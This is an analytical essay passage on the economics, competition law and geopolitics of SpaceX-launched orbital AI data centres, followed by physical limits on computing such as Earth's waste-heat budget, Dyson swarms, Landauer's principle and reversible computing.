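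Ninety days is a short time to replace that much computing, since even xAI's first Memphis site took 122 days to build. But ending the contract would also hurt SpaceX. Anthropic's payments of $15 billion a year equal 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, and SpaceX's AI division had an operating loss of $6.4 billion that year.

Musk has hinted at conditions other than price. In May 2026 he described a plan to lease computing on Earth and in space to other AI companies and said he would hold them accountable for their content, California Insider reports. Cloud companies routinely forbid some uses of their machines, but such a condition matters more here because the company leasing the computing competes with its customers and Musk controls it. He was due to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the share sale.

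Google owns part of SpaceX, but this gives it little protection. Google and the investment firm Fidelity together bought just under 10% in 2015 for $1 billion. A stake of a few per cent gives Google a share of the profits but not enough votes to overrule Musk. Google negotiated with SpaceX about launches in May 2026 and later hired Blue Origin, which suggests it wants a second supplier.

The prospectus confirms that Musk would be rewarded for putting data centres in space. He holds 302,072,285 restricted shares in 12 instalments, tied to market values from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion. He earns each instalment only if SpaceX reaches the required market value and completes data centres off the Earth "capable of delivering 100 terawatts of compute per year". Each instalment was set at 0.2% of the company, so all 12 would be worth about $158 billion at the highest market value.

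A terawatt is already a rate, so it is unclear whether "per year" means total capacity or capacity added each year. Either way, launching 100 terawatts from Earth would take more than nine million full Starships, even using SpaceX's own figure for the weight of its satellites. The reward is too remote to explain decisions about the next few years. But Musk can already vote the shares, which carry about 5% of all votes.

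### What SpaceX could charge

A monopolist's prices are limited by its customers' next-best option. For now, an AI company that dislikes SpaceX's terms can build on the ground, so it would pay no more for launch than the break-even price of roughly $120 per kilogram. If launching on Starship costs SpaceX $50 per kilogram, SpaceX's own AI division could have computing about 18% cheaper than its rivals'. A rival with better chips could easily make up for that advantage.

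This limit disappears if companies can no longer build on the ground. A gigawatt of AI computing could earn $60 to $65 billion over a satellite's five-year life, about twice what it would cost in orbit. SpaceX could then demand a large part of the difference. The argument about concentration of power is therefore strongest in Nishball and colleagues' "Elon Musk" scenario.

Most of what AI companies need will remain outside SpaceX's control. Orbit would host only a small share of new computing into the mid-2030s, even if the number of Starship flights doubled every year, and SpaceX buys its AI chips from outside suppliers. Customers and most of the networks that serve them are on Earth. Competitors also have time to catch up, since Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects it to take "a decade or so" before orbital data centres seem normal (Quartz (2026)). By then, the larger version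 of New Glenn or China's Long March 9 may be flying.

Competition law would help rivals somewhat, but slowly. American law forbids winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting out competitors, but not monopoly itself. The Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that companies may generally choose whom they deal with. It had made an exception in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), where a company ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival. SpaceX might therefore run a greater legal risk by dropping a launch customer it has long served than by turning away a new one. European law can force a dominant company to share a facility, but generally only if rivals cannot do without it. That would be hard to prove about orbit as long as ground sites are available.

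### From county boards to Washington

Power would also move between governments. Counties would lose their power to refuse a data center or bargain over its taxes, because a satellite needs no local site. Leicht adds that protesters, who now work through local officials, would lose much of their influence.

The FAA, the FCC and the few places with launch pads would make the important decisions. Leicht expects national officials to ignore protests more easily, because they can appeal to national security and the wider economy. He suggests, half-jokingly, that the FCC's chairman and the mayor of Starbase could be among the most influential people in AI by 2031.

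Starbase, the Texas town around SpaceX's launch site, has about 500 residents and more than 4,000 SpaceX workers, and its mayor is a SpaceX executive. A town like that will hardly restrain the company. But Leicht exaggerates the mayor's importance, since the FAA decides how often Starship may fly. SpaceX's planned site in Louisiana would also give that state some bargaining power.

The greater problem is that neither federal agency has a mandate to govern AI. An administration could still use its power over launches to press an AI company on unrelated matters. Leicht cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which it labelled the company a supply-chain risk, as a sign of how much depends on who happens to hold a relevant power.

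SpaceX might also gain too much influence over its regulators. SatNews' *SpaceX Regulatory Strategy at the FCC* (2026) finds tension between SpaceX and the FCC and no sign of regulatory capture. In April 2026, for example, the FCC dismissed a SpaceX petition to change the rules for some mobile-satellite frequencies. But the agency waived several safeguards in the Starmind licence, and its chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed the project as a way to "reinforce our economic leadership", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

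The federal government and SpaceX depend on each other. Federal agencies provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, and NASA relies on SpaceX's Dragon capsule to carry astronauts. When President Trump threatened Musk's government contracts during a quarrel in June 2025, Musk said he would retire Dragon, then took it back within hours.

### Countries without rockets

Leicht worries most about middle powers, countries such as Canada and Australia that are rich but have no leading AI company. He has advised them to host data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access to the best models. Each finished project also gives a country a record of building quickly, which helps it win the next one. In the long run, that record may matter more than the first data centre.

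The option of building in orbit would weaken the strategy even if companies kept building on Earth, because a company that can launch satellites can turn down a host country that asks for too much. Leicht therefore wants many countries to make deals now, without waiting to see how the first deals turn out.

AI companies' threat to leave host countries for orbit is still weak. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2025 to host a 5-gigawatt campus for American companies. Moving that much computing to orbit would take about 760 full Starship flights at Starmind's licensed weight, some 150 times as many as Starship has made in any year. Host countries probably have until the early 2030s before the threat becomes serious, and longer if launch prices fall slowly.

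Leicht suggests that some of them could host launch sites instead. Rockets carrying satellites to dawn-dusk orbits need a clear path north or south over the sea, and he names Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia as candidates. Companies might value a site outside the United States, as might US allies who want one that the US government does not own.

Hosting launch sites would probably give these countries less influence than data centres do. New Zealand's existing site serves Rocket Lab's Electron, which lifts about 300 kilograms, less than a tenth of a Starmind satellite's permitted weight. A site for Starship would need far larger pads and fuel plants. The United States also restricts the export of rocket technology, and its agreements with several of these countries leave Americans in control of the equipment. A host country could refuse launches, but American companies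 launching there would still be subject to American law.

Countries also keep power over whatever a company owns or sells within their borders. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's Brazilian accounts because of violations by X, the social network that Musk controlled but SpaceX did not yet own. Starlink at first kept serving its customers without charge, then agreed to block X as the court had ordered. Other governments would have less to seize if an orbital data centre had few foreign customers or assets.

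### China's position

China is the only other country that could plausibly build a large orbital computing industry. In May 2025, the company ADA Space and the state-backed Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body constellation. They plan about 2,800 in total, linked by lasers. The first 12 process data in orbit that satellites would otherwise send down raw, and together they perform about five million billion operations a second. Nvidia gives a speed roughly 700 times higher for a single computer it designed for Starmind, although it counts simpler operations. Three-Body is an early test of the software and the links, and it is far smaller than the American plans.

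China lacks both a cheap heavy rocket and unrestricted access to the best AI chips. A late start in orbit would matter less to China than to a middle power, because China can build power stations and data centres on the ground very quickly.

China's main strength is solar panels. It makes more than 80% of the world's supply, and Leicht thinks panels could become as scarce for orbital data centres as gas turbines are for those on the ground. Under Forethought's assumptions, launching 100 gigawatts of compute a year would take about 160 gigawatts of panels. Chinese factories can make more than 1,000 gigawatts a year, so the danger is an export ban rather than a lack of factories.

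A ban would hurt for a few years at most. Panels cost about a twentieth as much as the computing equipment they power, so an American company could pay several times the Chinese price without raising its total cost much. Musk said in January 2026 that SpaceX and Tesla were each working towards making 100 gigawatts of panels a year in the United States.

### Ways to spread control

The mildest proposal is for governments to divide their launch orders among several companies. Mojtaba Akhavan-Tafti, a University of Michigan researcher, recommends this in an article summarised by UA.News' *SpaceX turns away Falcon 9 customers to focus on Starship*. This has worked before, when NASA contracts helped SpaceX survive. In 2025 the Pentagon split 54 launches between SpaceX, United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin. But a few dozen government flights cannot pay for a rocket that has to fly thousands of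 times, and United Launch Alliance's Vulcan and Blue Origin's New Glenn were grounded this summer.

Akhavan-Tafti also advises satellite owners to design payloads that fit several rockets. This requires no new law and would let owners switch suppliers if one turned them away. However, they would lose some of Starship's advantage because they would have to design for the smallest of those rockets. The approach also won't help until a second cheap rocket exists.

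Regulators could go further and make SpaceX carry rivals' satellites on equal terms. In 1912 the Supreme Court ordered the railway companies that controlled the crossings at St. Louis to admit competitors on reasonable terms. Equal access would directly address the fear that SpaceX will favour xAI. But when flights are scarce, somebody has to choose whose satellites go first, and a regulator would need to know SpaceX's true costs to judge whether its prices were fair. A strict rule made now could also discourage Blue Origin and others from investing in rockets they would have to share.

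Breaking up SpaceX would remove the motive to favour its own AI. In 1934, Congress similarly forced aircraft makers to separate from airlines, which split Boeing from United. SpaceX would reasonably object that Starlink and orbital computing supply the steady demand that justifies building Starship. A break-up before Starship is reliable might make launches more expensive for everyone.

Heffernan reports that the Secure World Foundation asked the FCC to approve Starmind in phases, each dependent on a successful demonstration. This would have left more room in the best orbits for latecomers. The FCC refused, but it could still make phased approval a general rule. Such a rule would also slow smaller companies, which are less able to withstand delays.

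Leicht proposes deciding who should oversee computing in space before much of it exists. Congress could give the job to an agency with knowledge of AI and require it to publish its reasons, so that the power would not fall by default to whoever licenses rockets. Lawmakers would be designing rules for an industry that may stay small, but a short law naming the responsible agency would waste little effort if orbital computing failed. Open access and a break-up can wait until SpaceX's rivals need its rockets to grow.

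## Computing far beyond Earth orbit and the physical limits

The case for orbital computing in the 2030s depends on launch prices, gas turbines and permits, all of which can change. Heat sets a more lasting limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, as a satellite does. If energy use on the ground kept growing, that heat would eventually make the planet too warm to live on, even if nobody burned fossil fuels.

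### How much heat the Earth can take

Climate scientists express a change in the Earth's heat balance as a forcing, in watts per square metre of surface. The Earth's surface covers about 510 trillion square metres, so 510 terawatts of extra heat would cause a forcing of 1 watt per square metre. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of 19 terawatts, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the resulting forcing at about 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air cause a forcing of about 2.7 watts per square metre.

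Energy use could grow 27-fold before its heat reached 1 watt per square metre, and about 70-fold before it matched the heating from today's greenhouse gases. In Balbi and Lingam's simple model, 1 watt per square metre warms the planet by 0.3 degrees, but the model leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. The usual estimate of about 3 degrees of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide suggests that 1 watt per square metre would cause about 0.8 degrees in the long run.

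World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025. At that rate, it would reach 510 terawatts in about 195 years. Energy use has grown sixfold over some 75 years, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. At that average rate, about 2.4% a year, supply would reach 510 terawatts in 135 years.

Balbi and Lingam calculate that if energy use grew by 1% a year, waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Cutting waste heat tenfold would delay this by only about 230 years.

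Computing is a small part of total energy use but is growing much faster. The 338 gigawatts of data centres that Nishball and colleagues think possible outside China by 2030 would be less than a thousandth of 510 terawatts. If data centres kept up the nearly fourfold growth in four years that this figure implies, they would pass 510 terawatts around 2052. That is 27 times the world's current energy use, so something else would almost certainly stop the growth first. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) reports a similar calculation by the astronomers Laughlin and Adams with slower growth, in which it takes about a century for computing to need more power than the Earth receives.

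### Low orbit does not escape the limit

Solar power on the ground adds less heat than gas or nuclear power, because the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. A panel in a desert still adds some, because it is darker than the ground under it. If the desert reflects 30% of the light and the panel 10%, the panel absorbs an extra 20%. With cells that turn 20% of the light into electricity, that is one watt of extra heat per watt of electricity. A nuclear plant gives off about three watts. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives only 0.2 watts for solar, because it treats all the light the panel absorbs as useful energy.

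A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit does no better than the desert panel. It catches sunlight that would have missed the Earth and radiates all of it as heat. Its solar panel absorbs about 1,200 watts per square metre to produce 250 watts of electricity. At Google's altitude, the Earth fills about a quarter of the view from each face, so about 300 watts go towards the Earth for every 250 watts the chips use. The upper atmosphere would send part of this heat back to space, but moving a data centre into low orbit would still do little to relieve the Earth's heat limit.

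To escape the limit, companies would have to put their satellites much farther out. Less than 1% of the heat from a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, reaches the Earth.

### Where the nine orders of magnitude come from

Forethought lists long-run growth as an advantage of orbital data centres and says they could scale to nine orders of magnitude beyond what is possible on Earth. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 2.2 billion times the roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts that the Earth intercepts, or a little over nine orders of magnitude more.

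But this figure is for orbits around the Sun. The sunlight that passes between the Earth's edge and the top of low Earth orbit, at 2,000 km, is only about 0.7 times what the Earth receives, so low orbit could not double the supply.

People who discuss such growth often use the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Type I civilisation works on the scale of a planet, Type II of a star and Type III of a galaxy. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, points out that the original scale measured the power a civilisation puts into its broadcasts, and that most people now use it much more loosely.

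SpaceX's application describes the Starmind constellation as "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to *FCC Invites Elon Musk's SpaceX To Comment On Orbital Datacenter Plan* (Shaikh, 2026). At 175 gigawatts, the full constellation would use about one part in two quadrillion of the Sun's output. The phrase states an ambition and is not evidence about whether Starmind will be profitable.

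### Dyson's swarm

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed capturing a star's whole energy output. He wanted to tell astronomers what to look for if other civilisations existed, and did not claim that humans would do this. He argued that growth of 1% a year for 3,000 years multiplies a population and its industry about a trillion times, so any long-lived industrial species should soon need all of its star's light.

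Dyson proposed building a shell around the Sun from the mass of Jupiter. Taking the planet apart would use as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. At twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, the shell would be two to three metres thick, enough for people to live on. It would radiate all the solar energy it absorbed as infrared from a surface at 200 to 300 kelvin, so Dyson suggested that astronomers search for stars that glow in the infrared.

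Dyson wrote of a shell, but a solid one would be unstable. He told critics the same year that he meant a swarm of separate collectors, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect other civilisations.

Collisions are a far greater danger in a swarm than in a crowded low orbit. Lacki calculates that if collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun blocked all its light and moved in random orbits without steering, each would hit another within about two months. The fragments would set off a chain reaction of collisions within days. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Collectors of the right size and weight can hold stable orbits with the help of sunlight's pressure, and operators could stack those orbits in parallel planes so that they do not cross.

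### Taking Mercury apart in 31 years

The most detailed construction plan comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to show that a civilisation could easily send probes to every galaxy within reach, and the title refers to the six hours of sunlight needed to launch them. They would build the swarm out of Mercury, which is close to the Sun and has weak gravity. Their plan has five assumptions:

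- The collectors turn a third of the sunlight into power delivered to Mercury.
- Work starts with one square kilometre of panels on the surface.
- A tenth of the power goes into throwing material off the planet.
- Turning that material into collectors in orbit takes five years.
- Half the material is usable.

Each square kilometre of panels at Mercury's distance can then power the lifting of about 34 kilograms a second. In five years that is enough for nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors, at the 3.9 kilograms per square metre that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, and these power the next round. Six rounds of 700-fold growth cover the whole sphere around the Sun, so the plan takes only 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. If processing took ten years instead of five, the plan would take roughly 50 years.

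The assumed weight of the collectors is reasonable, given that the newest Starlink's solar array weighs about 2.2 kilograms per square metre. The assumption that machines can do all the work with nobody on site, including building more machines, is harder to meet. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can eventually automate any task they can perform. Without full automation, the growth stops after the first round.

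The blogger thequantummilkman found in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that waste heat would slow the schedule. Towards the end, the swarm would send much of the Sun's power to Mercury, and the planet would have to radiate the waste heat from its surface. Even if half the power went into lifting the planet's material, the lifting would take about 850 years if the surface had to stay below 2,000 kelvin, roughly where its rocks melt. At 4,000 kelvin, near the melting point of the most heat-resistant material known, it would take about 53 years.

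Lighter collectors would solve most of this problem. If they needed only a hundredth of Mercury's mass, the energy for lifting would fall about 60-fold, and the 850 years would become 14. Iron collectors would then be about five thousandths of a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest an even thinner film held by a frame, though the frame adds weight. The objection undermines the 31-year figure but not the idea that such a project could take decades or centuries.

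### Factories on the Moon

The Moon is a more plausible first place to try manufacturing in space. Escaping its gravity takes 2.8 million joules per kilogram, compared with 63 million for the Earth's. It has no air, so an electric launcher on the ground could throw cargo directly into space. Lunar soil consists mostly of oxygen, silicon and metals such as iron and aluminium, which could be made into solar cells, frames and radiators.

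The chips would have to come from Earth for a long time, because a modern chip factory depends on thousands of specialised suppliers. On a four-tonne Starmind satellite, Nvidia's computer weighs about 500 kilograms. If lunar factories made everything else, launches from Earth would fall from about 152 Starship flights per gigawatt to 19. These figures exclude the flights that deliver the factories, and each Starship bound for the Moon has to refuel in orbit from several others.

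Even this eightfold saving would not make the largest ambitions practical. Launching just the computers for the 100 terawatts in Musk's pay agreement would take about 1.9 million Starship flights. Computing on that scale would need chip factories in space as well.

Satellites made on the Moon would also suit distant orbits better than low ones. A satellite falling from the Moon reaches the Earth at about 11 kilometres a second and has to slow by more than 3 kilometres a second to enter low orbit.

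### The Moon, L1 and deep space

The table compares possible sites. The panel temperature is for a dark sheet that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides. L1 is a point about 1.5 million km from the Earth towards the Sun, where a satellite can keep pace with the Earth all year.

| Site | Sunlight (W per m²) | Time in sunlight | Temperature | Signal there and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn-dusk orbit, 650 km | 1,361 | 96% | Panel about 60 °C | Up to 0.08 seconds |
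| Moon, equator | 1,361 | 50% | Ground from 120 °C to −170 °C | 2.6 seconds |
| Sun-Earth L1 | 1,390 | 100% | Panel about 60 °C | 10 seconds |
| Orbit at Mercury's distance | 9,160 | 100% | Panel about 260 °C | 10 to 23 minutes |
| Orbit at Jupiter's distance | 50 | 100% | Panel about −130 °C | 70 to 103 minutes |

The Moon's surface is a poor place for a data centre. Night there lasts two weeks, so a kilowatt of chips would need about 354 kilowatt-hours of storage. At the $125 per kilowatt-hour that Forethought assumes on Earth, the batteries would cost $44,000, more than the chips, not counting transport to the Moon. Cooling is also hard. At noon on the equator, a vertical radiator at 40 °C would absorb more heat from the ground than it gave off. Some ridges near the poles are in sunlight more than 80% of the time and stay much cooler, but they are small.

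L1 has constant sunlight and no Earth nearby to heat the radiators. Its ten-second delay would rule out a chatbot but hardly affect a two-month training run, provided all the chips were at L1 and had fast links to one another. Nishball and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they call the delay "a clear deal-breaker". The stronger objection is that L1 offers very little benefit. A panel there produces about 6% more energy than one in Google's orbit, and about a quarter of the satellite's launch mass would be propellant to get there. The satellite would also lose the protection of the Earth's magnetic field. L1 becomes attractive only if low orbits fill up or the Earth's heat limit starts to matter.

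Closer to the Sun, each panel collects almost seven times as much light, but silicon cells work badly at 260 °C. Armstrong and Sandberg think the lightest design would use large, thin mirrors to concentrate the light onto heat engines, possibly combined with solar cells. Farther out, the cold is attractive because of the physics of computing.

### Landauer's principle

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A bit of memory can hold 0 or 1. Erasing it means forcing it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one and the memory becomes more orderly. Total disorder, or entropy, cannot fall, so it has to rise somewhere else, normally as heat. The minimum is

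E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of whatever receives the heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Near 3 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, it is a hundred times less.

Today's chips use far more energy than the physical minimum. At Nvidia's stated speed for Kyber Galaxy, a Starmind satellite would use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, 17 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But one operation erases many bits. If it erases about a thousand, which is only a rough guess, the satellite would use about 17,000 times the minimum.

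Data centres could use several thousand times as much power as they do today before reaching the heat limit of 510 terawatts, and chips could in principle do about 17,000 times as much work per watt. Together, these increases would allow about 100 million times today's computing on Earth. Nobody knows how much of that engineers can achieve, but the heat limit is far off for computing even if AI grows enormously.

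Cooling chips to 3 kelvin gives the hundredfold energy saving only if the radiator is cold too, because a refrigerator that moves their heat to a radiator at 300 kelvin uses up the entire gain. Radiation falls with the fourth power of temperature, so a radiator at 30 kelvin sheds 10,000 times less heat per square metre than one at 300. Each erasure at 30 kelvin produces a tenth of the heat, so the computer needs 1,000 times as much radiator area for the same work. Cold computing therefore saves energy but needs far more material. In the 2030s, when launch costs are high and sunlight is free, operators will want to save material even if that means using more energy.

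### Nested shells

In *Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (1999) imagined using a whole star for computing, in a design named after Russian nesting dolls. An inner shell of computers would run on sunlight, the next shell on the heat the first gave off, and so on outwards, with each shell cooler than the last. Construction would depend on nanotechnology, and Bradbury conceded that heat and radiation damage would be serious problems.

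Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, found little or no benefit in the nesting. For computers at Landauer's limit, the number of bits a shell can erase is proportional to

1/(temperature of the heat it gives off) − 1/(temperature of the light it receives)

Suppose an inner shell around the Sun absorbs sunlight at 5,800 kelvin and gives off heat at 1,000 kelvin, and an outer shell absorbs that heat and gives it off at 300 kelvin. The inner shell's maximum rate of erasing bits is proportional to 1/1,000 − 1/5,800, and the outer shell's to 1/300 − 1/1,000. The 1/1,000 terms cancel when the two are added, so together the shells could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a second, the same as a single shell at 300 kelvin.

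A larger, colder shell does more computing because it extracts more useful energy from the light and uses less energy to erase each bit, as Wright explained in *Dyson Spheres* (2020). But halving the temperature only doubles the computing and takes 16 times the area. In the 2023 paper, Wright concludes that the best use of scarce material is a small, hot sphere close to the star.

### Computers that do not erase

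Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer does not have to erase any. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs a single bit, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the gate destroys information. A reversible gate produces enough extra output to recover the inputs.

This fills the memory with intermediate results, but the computer can remove them without erasing them. It runs the calculation forwards, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until the memory is as it was at the start. The computer has to use Landauer's minimum energy only for setting up the inputs and writing the answer.

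Energy is still lost when hardware makes errors, because correcting an error means erasing the wrong bit, and when a calculation is driven forwards at a finite speed, which causes something like friction. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) explain in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a gate running at half the speed loses half as much energy per step to this friction.

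Slow, efficient computers make sense when energy is scarce and hardware is cheap. For AI companies, hardware is expensive and electricity is a small part of their costs. Running chips at a tenth of the speed would mean buying ten times as many to do the same work.

### Would a civilisation wait for a colder universe?

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that the expansion of the universe will cool the radiation filling space from 3 kelvin to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years, after which the temperature will stay constant. By Landauer's principle, a joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. They argue that a civilisation that wants to do as much computing as possible should collect resources now, shut down, and use them much later. This is called the aestivation hypothesis, after the biological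 term for sleeping through a hot summer.

They offered it to explain why astronomers see no aliens. It requires civilisations that developed long before ours, spread widely, and coordinate so well that hardly anyone spends the energy early. These civilisations must also care nearly as much about the distant future as about the present, or waiting would not be worth it to them.

A real civilisation would gain much less than 10³⁰ because its own waste heat would keep it warmer than the sky around it. Even one spread over a sphere 160 million light years in radius, using a single watt in total, would sit at about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin. It would do best to compute extremely slowly, since spending the same energy 10,000 times more slowly gives ten times as much computing in total. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of memory errors. The universe will reach that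 temperature in some 270 billion years, which Sandberg and colleagues suggest as another sensible time to start.

The reply came from the economist Robin Hanson and the physicists Jess Riedel and Charles Bennett. Bennett did much of the founding work on reversible computing. The three argue that the resource a computer uses up is order, and that one bit of order is enough to erase one bit of error at any temperature. Today a civilisation can put its entropy in places other than the cold radiation of space, because the universe is full of things that are out of balance with one another. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the entropy must go into that radiation.

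For example, an ideal engine could run between two one-tonne blocks of rock, one at 300 kelvin and one at 400. It could power bit erasure and put the entropy into the cooler block until both reach 350 kelvin. This is enough for about 1.7 × 10²⁷ erasures whether the sky is at 3 kelvin or a billionth of that, so waiting for the sky to cool would not increase the number.

Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting would help a civilisation, but only once it controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every temperature difference within it. Until then, it has a reason to gather more matter, because heat that escapes uncontrolled into space loses some of its value. Their model leaves out complications of the real universe, such as how slowly heat leaves in the far future. But their argument rests on basic thermodynamics, and it removes the main reason for advanced civilisations to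 be dormant.

### What follows for decisions now

None of these limits gives companies a reason to put data centres in orbit in the 2030s. Low orbit does not relieve the Earth's heat limit, which computing could take many decades or centuries to reach. Energy use may also stop growing for other reasons long before then. Balbi and Lingam list slowing down, collapse and expansion into space as possible futures.

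There is also no physical reason to hurry. The Sun has about five billion years of fuel left, so waiting a century to start using its output would waste about one part in 50 million of what remains.

The speed of growth matters for decisions now if AI learns to run mines and factories without people. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, collectors multiply about 700-fold every five years, so a builder who started five years before the next would have about 700 times as many collectors. Even much slower growth would give the first builder a lasting lead. Whether this happens depends mainly on automation and much less on the price of a Starship flight.

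Governments have barely settled who may build such an industry. The Outer Space Treaty bans claims to territory in space, including on the Moon and the planets, but lawyers disagree about whether a company may keep what it mines there. Since 2015, the United States has let its companies keep what they mine. Governments would find it far easier to agree on limits before anyone has a factory on the Moon and an interest in protecting it.
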